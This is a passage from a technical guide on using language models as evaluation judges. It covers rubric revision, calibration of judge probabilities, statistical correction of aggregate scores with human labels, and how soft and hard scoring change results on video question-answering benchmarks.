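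Some of the largest gaps were in cases where the human labels seem to depend on a convention that the criteria omit. One dataset contains essays by school students learning English, and its middle level for grammar reads "Some errors in grammar and usage". The human raters had trained on such essays and probably knew how many errors to expect. The judges had only the written criteria, which described the top level as "native-like facility". Jev and the three language models placed the essays one to two levels too low on average and gave the right level at most 19% of the time, while one human rater matched the other 50% of the time.

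The same wording can also mean different things in different collections. Two sets of dialogue replies used identical text for "engaging", but these four judges rated replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human labels on one set and at most 0.31 below on the other. People may have compared each reply with the others in its set, which a judge that sees one reply at a time can't do.

Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, was given the same essay criteria without examples, and one version matched the human labels 51.0% of the time over all aspects of the essays, almost the same as the human raters' 51.4%. A missing convention therefore can't be the whole explanation. The paper calls its account exploratory because the conventions were inferred from the errors.

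Human raters can also be wrong. In one case, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges rated its accuracy lower, as the rubric required. Before changing a rubric to match human raters, the evaluator should decide whether the raters were applying a useful convention or making a mistake. A useful convention should be added to the rubric in the raters' own words, with a few of the answers that led them to adopt it.

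### Dropping what judges can't grade

Instead of rewriting a contested criterion, the evaluator can remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all judges agree on it. With n responses and unanimous verdicts on a of them, the score is

q = (a + 1) / (n + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion with few responses from getting an extreme score. If the judges agree on 8 of 10 responses, q is 9/12, or 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.80 removes the criterion. If they agree on 9, q is 0.83 and it stays. The method needs at least three judges, because with two the score adds no information beyond their ordinary agreement.

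On a set of legal tasks, the cut-off raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. This helps anyone who only needs scores that people would confirm, but removing hard questions raises agreement even if no judge improves. On these tasks, q had a correlation of only 0.127 with how well the judges matched people on a criterion. The judges also remained too lenient, marking 56% to 63% of criteria as met, while people marked 47%.

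The cut-off can greatly reduce coverage. On two sets of financial research tasks, it kept 286 of 624 criteria and 81 of 195, less than half in both cases. If the removed criteria concerned the soundness of a recommendation and the remaining ones its format, the total score would no longer measure the same thing. Evaluators should therefore read the removed criteria and report what they covered. The cut-off would also keep a criterion that all judges misread in the same way.

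A list of answer options is harder to shorten. If the evaluator removes B (speak to the colleague first), answers that belong under B will end up under A, C or N. It is usually better to merge two options that graders can't tell apart, or to drop the whole question.

### When to stop

The evaluator should test a revision on answers that nobody used in writing it. About 100 new answers are enough, with labels from three people who haven't seen the judge's labels. If the revision deliberately changed a rule, these people need the new rubric. If it was only meant to clarify an existing rule, they should use the original instructions, since the new wording could lead people and the judge to the same unintended reading.

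The judge then labels the same answers under both rubrics. Only answers on which the judge agrees with people under one rubric but not the other affect the comparison. Suppose there are 15 of these, and the judge agrees with people on 11 under the new rubric and on the other 4 under the old one. Agreement rises by 7 percentage points, but if the two rubrics were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 4% of the time. If the result is unclear, the evaluator can label more answers or keep the old rubric.

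Revision should stop in any of three situations:

- The judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.
- Most of the remaining disagreements have causes that rewording can't cure.
- A revision brings no gain on new answers. In that case, the evaluator returns to the previous version.

This list leaves out higher agreement among judges because Han and Kim achieved it without any detectable gain in agreement with experts. Each further revision needs another new sample, since an evaluator who keeps testing on the same 100 answers will gradually fit the rubric to them.

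## Calibrating labels and correcting totals

A judge that agrees with people well enough to use may still give weights that are too extreme, and its mistakes on individual answers can add up to a wrong total. The human-graded answers from the pilot can help correct both problems.

### Choosing a target

The evaluator first has to decide whether the judge's weights should match an answer key, people's vote shares or people's match ratings, because a judge can be calibrated to one of these and badly off on another. For example, graders who must pick one option for the answer "I'd email her and copy in our manager" might split evenly between A (tell the manager at once) and B (speak to the colleague first), while graders who rate each option separately might give both 0.9. A judge that gives A and B 0.5 each would match the vote shares exactly but be 0.4 too low on both match ratings.

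When there is no answer key, evaluators often use the majority choice as the target. A reliability table groups answers by the judge's weight and compares each group's average weight with the target. This one covers 200 invented answers and compares the judge's weight on option B with the majority choice and, separately, with the vote shares.

| Judge's weight on B | Answers | Average weight | Share of answers where most people chose B | Average vote share of B |
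|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The calibration error is the average gap between weight and target, with each group counted by its number of answers. It is 0 when the target is the majority choice and 0.09 when the target is the vote share. This judge's weights match how often B wins the vote but overstate the margin, so an evaluator who wants to report how divided people are should not use them without adjustment.

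Each group needs enough answers to be informative. With 20 answers in a group, the standard error of the share in the fourth column can be as high as 0.11, so a gap of 0.1 may be due to chance. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, form ten groups of equal size for each option, average the gaps, and then average over the options. Equal groups avoid the nearly empty rows that fixed boundaries can produce. A pilot of 100 answers probably supports at most five groups.

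### The Brier score

A judge can have a perfect reliability table even if its weights don't distinguish one answer from another. For example, if B gets half of all votes and the judge gives B 0.5 on every answer, the calibration error is 0. The Brier score penalises this failure as well as miscalibration. It is the squared error between the judge's weights and the target, averaged over all answers, so lower is better.

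Suppose the vote shares for an answer are A 0.3 and B 0.7. A judge that gives A 0.1 and B 0.9 is overconfident, with a squared error of (0.1 − 0.3)² + (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.08. That is still less than half the error of the hard label B (A 0, B 1), which is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

A hard label can have a lower error than a soft label when people nearly agree. If the vote shares are A 0.05 and B 0.95, the hard label B has an error of 0.005, while a judge's soft label of A 0.3 and B 0.7 has an error of 0.125. With two options and a correct top choice, the soft label has a lower error only if its weight on the top option is closer to that option's vote share than 1 is.

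The Brier score also works with a single vote per answer. If seven in ten people would choose B and the evaluator asks one person at random, the expected error is 0.42 for a judge that gives B 0.7, 0.50 for one that gives it 0.9 and 0.60 for the hard label. Each figure is 0.42 higher than the error against the full vote shares, because even a perfect judge can't predict a single vote. The differences between the judges stay the same, so over many answers the best weights still get the best score. With a panel of ten graders, sampling noise adds an average of 0.042 to the score on answers like this one.

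### Recalibrating on human-graded answers

If the weights are consistently too extreme, the evaluator can correct them with a formula fitted to human-graded answers. The simplest, temperature scaling, raises each weight to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum, where T is a single number chosen to give the best fit. With T = 2, which takes square roots, weights of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B become 0.25 and 0.75. If the vote shares are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, this reduces the squared error from 0.08 to 0.005.

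Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first, so it can't help with answers the judge has misread. It also leaves a weight of 0 at 0. Maia Polo and colleagues avoid zeros by adding a small constant, such as 0.01, to every weight before rescaling. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each weight with the average target value among answers with similar weights, while ensuring that a higher weight never gets a lower replacement. For the judge in the reliability table, it would turn 0.95 into about 0.85 and 0.05 into about 0.15. For match ratings, the evaluator should fit each option separately and not divide by the total.

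A calibration, like a revised rubric, should be tested on answers that weren't used to develop it. An evaluator with 200 graded answers could fit the calibration on 100 and report the Brier score on the other 100, before and after calibration. If the judge will later label answers to new questions, the test half should contain questions that are not in the fitting half.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested how few labels are enough. They used six judges, from GPT-4.1 to small open models, on rated responses from BiGGen Bench and on comparisons of two chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. They fitted their formula to between 20 and 320 human labels and tested it on a fifth of the data, over ten random splits. Averaged across the judges, the corrected probabilities had lower calibration error, higher accuracy and a better fit to the human labels than the raw ones. Ordinary logistic regression on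 the judge's probabilities also beat the raw output. Showing the judge graded examples in the prompt worked poorly by comparison.

The human labels used for fitting should be the kind the evaluator wants to match. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted T once to hard labels and once to vote shares, then measured both versions against vote shares on new items. The data were images with about 51 labels each and sentence pairs with 100 judgments each. The version fitted to hard labels had the worse Brier score for all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap was 0.002 to 0.003 on images, where people mostly agree, and 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs. Isotonic regression gave the same pattern.

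The two targets conflicted for DistilBERT. When Dogah fitted it to vote shares instead of hard labels, its Brier score against the votes improved from 0.184 to 0.140, but its calibration error against the majority choice rose from 0.091 to 0.130. Fitting to vote shares improved both figures for the other language models, so part of the gap on sentences probably has another cause. The hard labels came from a separate validation set, while the vote shares came from the same deliberately ambiguous collection as the test items. All the models are small classifiers with at most 340 million parameters, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current judges.

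### Whether the weights add anything to the top label

Recalibration could turn every "B" label into "B 0.8", which might fit the vote shares better on average without separating clear answers from doubtful ones. A judge's soft labels are worth keeping only if the weights vary with how clear each answer is.

*Beyond Hard Labels* tested this by asking three models for a probability for each category and comparing those probabilities with a hard label made from the same output. In one dataset, five people labelled each of 3,575 news sentences as factual, opinion or mixed. In the other, at least two people labelled each of 2,235 online comments for hate speech. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's vote shares. Lower values mean a closer match.

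| Judge | News, soft | News, hard | Comments, soft | Comments, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The soft labels were closer in all six comparisons. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the divergence penalises a hard label whenever a single person disagrees with it, and a judge that always gave its top option 0.8 might pass too. A second analysis is more convincing. Among news sentences that a model gave the same top label, those with a higher probability generally had a larger share of human votes for that label. This held for all three models on sentences labelled factual or opinion, but not on those labelled mixed. The difference between a judge's 0.6 and 0.9 can therefore be informative for one option but not for another, so the evaluator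 should make a reliability table for each option.

Raw probabilities from small open models can be much further from people's ratings. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and compared ways to correct its probabilities on 14 sets of human ratings, including summaries, chatbot replies and moral judgments. They report the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, so the figures below are not comparable with those above.

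| Correction | Average distance from people's ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to vote shares | 0.476 |
| Best formula applied to the output | 0.377 |
| Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.338 |

Steering adds a learned correction to the model's internal activations while it reads the answer. Fine-tuning, which *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) also uses, changes the model itself. Both need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. An evaluator without that access loses little, since the best formula achieved nearly 90% of the improvement from steering. That formula calculates each new weight from all the old ones, so it can move weight between options, which temperature scaling cannot do. Some of the remaining distance is sampling noise, because several datasets have only a few ratings per item. In early tests of steering,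 Lyu and colleagues found only limited transfer between benchmarks, so each new rating task probably needs its own human labels.

When a judge writes a single number instead, much of this information is lost. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and others did so 40% to 50% of the time. The ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the larger judges gave even the responses that GPT-4 had rejected an average of 7 to 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. As a result, ties were common. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same rating in about 42% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale.

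Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one, mostly solved the problem of ties. It picked the preferred response at least as often as written ratings did, with gains of up to 5 percentage points. Asking "is this response good?" and using the probability of "yes" also worked for choosing between two responses, but most of those probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they made poor graded scores. For one model with badly calibrated output, a simple classifier trained on its internal activations recovered information that the output had lost. These experiments tested ratings of response quality, and nobody has repeated them on match scores for options. An evaluator should still check whether scores bunch together, because a judge that gives every plausible option 0.8 or more can't show which one fits best.

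### Correcting a total

A judge whose labels look unbiased can still produce a biased total. Suppose the evaluator wants the share of respondents who would speak to the colleague first, which is option B. An answer is a true B if people agreed on that label. The judge's sensitivity is the share of true B answers that it labels B, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it labels as something other than B.

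Let θ be the true share of B, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge labels an answer B either because it is B and the judge recognises it, or because it isn't and the judge makes a mistake. The expected share of B labels is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 labels 62% of answers B, the corrected share is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are really B. The judge correctly labels 540 of those B and mislabels 80 of the other 400 as B, for a total of 620.

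The correction is small here because the two kinds of error almost cancel. If only 20% of answers were B, the same judge's estimate would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. These errors also shrink differences between groups. Two groups with true shares of 0.20 and 0.60 would appear to be 0.28 apart instead of 0.40, because every difference is multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.7 for this judge. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

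### The cost in precision

Dividing by J also magnifies random error, and the evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, m₁ the number of human-labelled answers that are B and m₀ the number that are not. Suppose people label a random 200 answers, 120 of them B, and the judge alone labels another 1,000. The three terms in the numerator are about 0.00024, 0.00032 and 0.00027. Their sum divided by 0.49 is 0.0017, so the standard error is 0.041 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.68. Without the correction, the interval would be 0.59 to 0.65, which is narrower only because it ignores the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a slightly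 worse judge, such uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true share, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.035, which is lower than the corrected figure. More generally, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat the human labels alone only if both are above about 0.85, even with unlimited judge labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

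The correction does badly here because it uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the 200 answers people labelled B. Prediction-powered inference uses both. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the human-labelled set. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human average and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets. The fraction is smaller for a worse judge, so a useless one does no harm. These are the standard errors for the example:

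| Estimate of the share of B | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 0.015, plus a bias of 0.02 |
| Human labels alone | 0.035 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 0.041 |
| Simple prediction-powered estimate | 0.031 |
| PPI++ | 0.026 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches in theory and simulations, and it too favours the prediction-powered ones for precision.

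They do require the human-labelled answers to resemble the rest. Suppose the evaluator reuses human labels from an earlier group of respondents in which only 20% of answers were B. The judge would have reported 34% there, so the simple method would subtract the difference, 0.14, from 0.62 and get 0.48. The formula with sensitivity and specificity still gives 0.60, as long as the judge makes the same mistakes on both groups. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It suits old human labels, or a sample in which the evaluator deliberately included more of a rare option. For a fresh random sample, PPI++ is better.

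Prediction-powered estimates can also use soft labels directly, so nobody has to decide which option each answer truly belongs to. For example, a judge might give option B an average weight of 0.62 over all answers. If its average on the human-labelled sample is 0.60, and B's average share of the human votes there is 0.57, the corrected estimate for B is 0.62 + (0.57 − 0.60) = 0.59.

*Beyond Hard Labels* tested whether correcting totals with human labels works better with soft or hard labels from the judge. It estimated differences between groups, such as how much more opinion appears in left- or right-leaning news than in centrist news. The study ran the three models on its news and comment datasets and a third dataset on protests, which made nine combinations. Without human correction, soft labels gave the smaller error in only five of the nine, and Qwen3-32B did better with hard labels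 on all three datasets. With correction, soft labels gave the smaller error in all nine. They reduced it by 3% to 21% with the simple correction, and by 1% to 4% when a statistical model first learned from the human labels how to use the judge's output. With that second method, soft labels reduced the human labelling needed by roughly 6% to 12% on the news and protest data at the smaller labelling budgets shown, and by less on the comments. The advantage disappeared in a simulated control where the soft labels held no extra information. Soft labels are therefore worth keeping if the totals will be corrected, but an evaluator without human labels can't assume that they make the totals more accurate.

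### Several options

With more than two options, a table of error rates replaces sensitivity and specificity. This confusion matrix shows how a judge labels answers that people put under each option:

| Judge's label | People chose A | People chose B | People chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose the judge reports 29% A, 53% B and 18% C. Each reported share is the sum of the true shares, each multiplied by its rate in that row. Only true C answers get the label C, so the true share of C is 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.20, and A and B together make up the other 0.80. If a is the true share of A, the first row gives 0.8a + 0.1(0.80 − a) = 0.29, so a = 0.30 and the true share of B is 0.50. In general, the evaluator finds the true shares by multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the reported shares. If the judge gives soft labels, the evaluator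 can use its average weights in place of the rates and the reported shares.

N needs its own row and column, or the correction will treat answers that fit no option as if they fit one. Four options involve 12 separate error rates and ten involve 90, and the rate for a rare option may be estimated from only a handful of answers. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review grades and used 200 others to estimate the matrix. The judge graded 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. The true number of "weak reject" papers was 300, but the judge counted 322 and the correction lowered this to 280. The corrected figures for these two grades also varied between runs three to five times as much as the raw ones.

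A corrected share can be negative. If this judge labelled only 5% of answers as A and none as C, the formula would give A a share of −0.07, because a judge that mislabels 10% of B answers as A should label at least 10% of all answers as A. A negative share means that the error rates are too uncertain or don't apply to these answers. Merging options that the judge often confuses makes the estimates more stable.

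### When error rates differ between respondents

Everything so far assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every respondent's answers. This assumption often fails when the respondents are different models or groups of people. Suppose two models both choose B in 60% of their answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
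| Answers labelled correctly | 86% | 86% |
| Share of B according to the judge | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Corrected with the rates for Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The judge is equally accurate on both models, but its scores show a gap of 0.12 between them when there is none. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws on epidemiology to explain that the bias in a comparison is the difference between the two signed errors (here +0.02 and −0.10), which overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Using one model's error rates for both widens the gap to 0.17.

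The same thing happens with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. On biology, Gemma was better by 0.048. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Error rates shared between the models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
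| Separate error rates for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++ with human labels for each model | +0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

Using shared error rates led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Using separate rates avoided this, but the interval was too wide to be useful because J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overstated the lead threefold. On mathematics, the judges were better and the models were almost tied, with a true difference of 0.003. The shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen, while the PPI++ estimates were close to zero.

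Fiedler recommends estimating J for each respondent, along with the difference between respondents and its uncertainty, before sharing any correction between them. Sharing a correction can still be unsafe when the difference is near zero. In the invented example, J is 0.70 for one model and 0.75 for the other, but their errors run in opposite directions, so sensitivity and specificity are worth comparing separately.

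Differences like these are likely whenever respondents write in different styles. Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six of their judges scored long responses lower than people did on both benchmarks, and gave less credit to creative and engaging responses on Chatbot Arena. If one model writes long answers and another writes short ones, a judge that scores long answers lower than people do will have different error rates for the two models. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers and combining the results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves open how to handle error rates that vary with the answer.

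For most comparisons, the evaluator should have people label a random sample of each respondent's answers, preferably to the same questions, and apply PPI++ to each respondent separately. If the expected gap between respondents is small, having people compare the answers directly may be cheaper than a good correction. In the case study in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the corrected estimate to replace direct paired ratings.

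### Judges with bounded error rates

When human labels are scarce, the estimated error rates can be far off by chance, and so can any correction based on them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by restricting both error rates to plausible bounds. Within those bounds, the method searches for the sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity) that, together with the true share, make all the observed labels most likely.

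The bounds come from the human-labelled answers. In the example with 120 B answers and 80 others, the judge labelled 108 of the B answers and 16 of the others as B. The default setting, a 75% credible interval, would keep the sensitivity between about 0.86 and 0.92 and the false-positive rate between 0.16 and 0.26. The bounds widen when there are fewer human labels.

Without bounds, this kind of estimate is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Bounds reduce the random variation further but introduce a bias if the true rates lie outside them. Shen and colleagues prove that, for fixed error rates, accepting this bias makes the estimate more accurate in small samples but not in large enough ones, because the random variation shrinks as data accumulate and the bias does not. Their proofs don't cover the practical version, which estimates the bounds from labels it then reuses, so the evidence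 for that version comes from experiments.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same effect as adding a tenth more human labels. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for answers with higher and lower judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. This larger gain suggests that letting the error rates vary between answers matters more than bounding them.

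So far, the method handles only yes-or-no labels. An evaluator with options A, B, C and N would have to estimate each share separately, and the four shares might not sum to 1. Each respondent also still needs their own human labels, because bounds don't make it safe to share error rates between respondents.

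## Soft and hard scoring compared in benchmarks

An evaluator has to decide which total to calculate before correcting it. On a benchmark with an answer key, the same labels can produce at least four different scores, which don't always rank the same model first.

### Four scores from the same labels

Suppose two models each answer four questions, each with four options. Graders assign the correct option weights of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 for Model 1's answers, and 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 for Model 2's.

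| Score | Mark for one answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the key | The weight itself | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| Top option only | 1 if the key has the highest weight, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Thresholded rating | 1 if the key's weight is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half credit | 1 from a weight of 0.8, half from 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Model 1 scores higher with a cutoff of 0.5 on the correct option's weight, and Model 2 scores higher on that option's average weight. Scoring by the top option also depends on how the remaining weight is distributed. Model 2's last two answers each give the correct option 0.4. They count as wrong if one wrong option has the other 0.6, but as correct if three wrong options have 0.2 each.

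A model's soft score, which is its average weight, equals the average of its hard scores over all possible cuts between 0 and 1. This is because an answer's weight equals the share of cuts it passes. An answer with a weight of 0.6 passes every cut up to 0.6, which is 60% of them. In the example, Model 1 leads only when the cut is above 0.4 and no higher than 0.6. A model that leads at every cut also leads on the soft score, so an evaluator can check for reversals by calculating the hard score at several cuts.

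Whether soft or hard scoring is better depends on what the weights mean. If 0.6 is the probability that an answer expresses the key, the best estimate of Model 1's number of correct answers is 1.9 out of 4, and a cut at 0.5 wrongly counts three doubtful answers as certain. If 0.6 means that an answer contains part of what the question asked for, a cut can be reasonable because a partial answer may be useless. For example, someone who needs both the name of a drug and the dose can't use an answer that gives only the name.

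### Six video benchmarks scored several ways

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, scored the same free-text answers in three ways. They used six video question-answering benchmarks and four respondents. One respondent was Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering directly. The other three were agents that search a video step by step: Deep Video Discovery (DVD), Active Video Perception (AVP) and the proprietary system Gaia. All four answered the questions both with and without the options.

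Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated each free-text answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. Piercy and colleagues report the mean rating and the share of answers rated at least 80, which the rubric describes as "mostly correct". They also used answer matching with the full list of options. The matcher saw the question, the options and the answer, but not the video, and either chose an option or abstained. An abstention counted as wrong. These are the results for direct answering, with Claude's ratings:

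| Benchmark | Questions | Options shown | Mean rating | Rated 80 or more (%) | Matched to the key (%) | Matcher abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 86.7 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 77.1 | 6.9 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 73.9 | 5.5 |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 84.1 | 74.6 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| QBench-Video | 868 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 5.4 |
| Perception Test | 454 | 82.6 | 72.1 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 9.2 |
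| Video-MME v2 | 3,200 | 68.2 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 49.3 | 10.1 |

EgoSchema has the widest spread. Many of its questions ask for a summary of a long activity, and its options are whole sentences. An answer can describe the right activity in different words, or leave out a detail, and get a rating of 60. The matcher can still count that answer as correct because it only has to find the closest option. Matching raises the score from 22.6 with the threshold to 73.9, which closes 51 of the 58 points between the thresholded score and multiple choice. Neither is the true score, because the thresholded score measures how completely an answer reproduces the key, while the matched score measures whether the answer is closer to the key than to the four other options.

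On LVBench, matching closes only 4 points of the 20-point gap. The matcher abstained on about one answer in eight, and excluding those answers would raise its reported accuracy from 68% to 77%.

The ranking of the respondents also depends on the score. These are the results for all four on EgoSchema:

| Respondent | Options shown | Mean, Claude | 80 or more, Claude | Mean, GPT | 80 or more, GPT | Matched | Abstained |
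|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 58.0 | 30.2 | 73.9 | 5.5 |
| Gaia | 81.0 | 55.1 | 18.2 | 48.7 | 24.2 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| DVD | 73.8 | 54.1 | 25.4 | 47.5 | 25.6 | 67.3 | 14.7 |
| AVP | 71.8 | 47.6 | 9.2 | 44.7 | 15.4 | 72.1 | 7.1 |

With Claude as the judge, direct answering has a higher mean rating than DVD but fewer answers above the cut. The difference above the cut is only 14 answers out of 500, so it could be chance, and with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, direct answering leads on both scores. The reversal between Gaia and DVD is more convincing because it appears with both judges. Gaia has the higher mean and DVD has the larger share above the cut, although Gaia's lead on the mean is only about one point. On NExT-QA, which has ten times as many questions, the same reversal appears with Claude but not with GPT.

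DVD seems to have given more very good answers and more useless ones, which would explain its high share above the cut, its lower mean and the 14.7% of its answers that matched no option. In each of these reversals, matching and ordinary multiple choice put the same method ahead as the mean rating does. This is a reason to summarise these answers by the mean, although matching also gives credit to answers that are only roughly right. AVP has the lowest ratings, but after matching it scores nearly as well as direct answering, perhaps because its answers were incomplete but closer to the right option than to any other.

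### How much the cut and the judge matter

Piercy and colleagues chose the cutoff of 80 in advance, based on the rubric's wording, and then tried other cutoffs. The table shows averages over all combinations of benchmark, respondent and judge.

| Score for free text | Average | Points below multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 60.6 | 14.1 |
| Cut at 50 | 61.8 | 13.0 |
| Cut at 60 | 59.6 | 15.2 |
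| Cut at 70 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| Cut at 80 | 45.7 | 29.1 |
| Cut at 90 | 32.5 | 42.2 |

Hiding the options appears to lower scores more than three times as much at the highest cutoff as at the lowest, even though the answers are the same. The cutoff matters so much because most ratings were neither 0 nor 100, including about 80% of those in the median set of results.

A cutoff can also conflict with the rubric. The rubric gives 60 to 80 to a count that is off by one, so a wrong count is marked correct if the judge gives it 80. The same answer would be wrong on a multiple-choice question with the options 1, 2, 3 and 5.

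The two judges differed by up to 14.7 points on the mean rating of the same answers, and by up to 11.9 points on the share above the cut. Across repeated runs with the same judge, the standard deviation was at most 0.65 points. A small error margin from repeated runs is therefore a poor guide to how much the score would change with a different judge.

### Showing the options only at the last step

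Piercy and colleagues also get a hard label without a matcher, using a method they call option-delayed replay. An agent searches the video and answers in free text without seeing the options. The researchers then reopen the saved search, show the agent the options and make it choose one without searching further.

Replay scored within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice for all three agents on all six benchmarks. On EgoSchema, Gaia scored 80.8 with replay and 81.0 with the options in view from the start. The options therefore helped the agents mainly to choose an answer and did little to help them search. Replay also beat matching in 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, partly because it never abstains.

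The agent can still eliminate options or reconsider its answer at the last step. Models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy without any video, and replay does not remove that advantage. Replay suits an evaluator who wants a search without hints and a score that needs no judge. The evaluator still needs a rating or a matcher to measure the quality of the free-text answer itself.

The size of this effect depends on the cut. Replay closed 79% to 100% of Gaia's gap between free text and multiple choice with a cut at 80, and 33% to 100% with a cut at 50.

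### Equal totals with different answers

The video results come from ratings on a long scale, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a three-level scale in *OVO-S-Bench*. The benchmark normally uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models can keep track of places and layouts in a video. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 answered 200 questions in free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 90 answers fully correct, 40 partly correct and 70 wrong. A second judge agreed on whether the answer was fully correct for 96% of the questions.

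Counting only fully correct answers gives a score of 45.0%. Giving half credit for partly correct answers raises it to 55.0%, close to the 55.5% that GPT-5.4 scored on the same questions when it could see the options. The half-credit and multiple-choice scores were within two points at each of the benchmark's four difficulty levels.

The totals agree because two differences cancel. Seeing the options helps with questions that the model can't answer unaided, which raises the multiple-choice score. A single letter also gives no credit for partial knowledge, which lowers it. Li and colleagues report that 37% of the questions failed under multiple choice had a partly or fully correct free-text answer. From that figure and the totals, we can work out roughly how the 200 questions divide:

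| Free-text answer | Multiple choice right | Multiple choice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly correct | 97 | 33 |
| Wrong | 14 | 56 |

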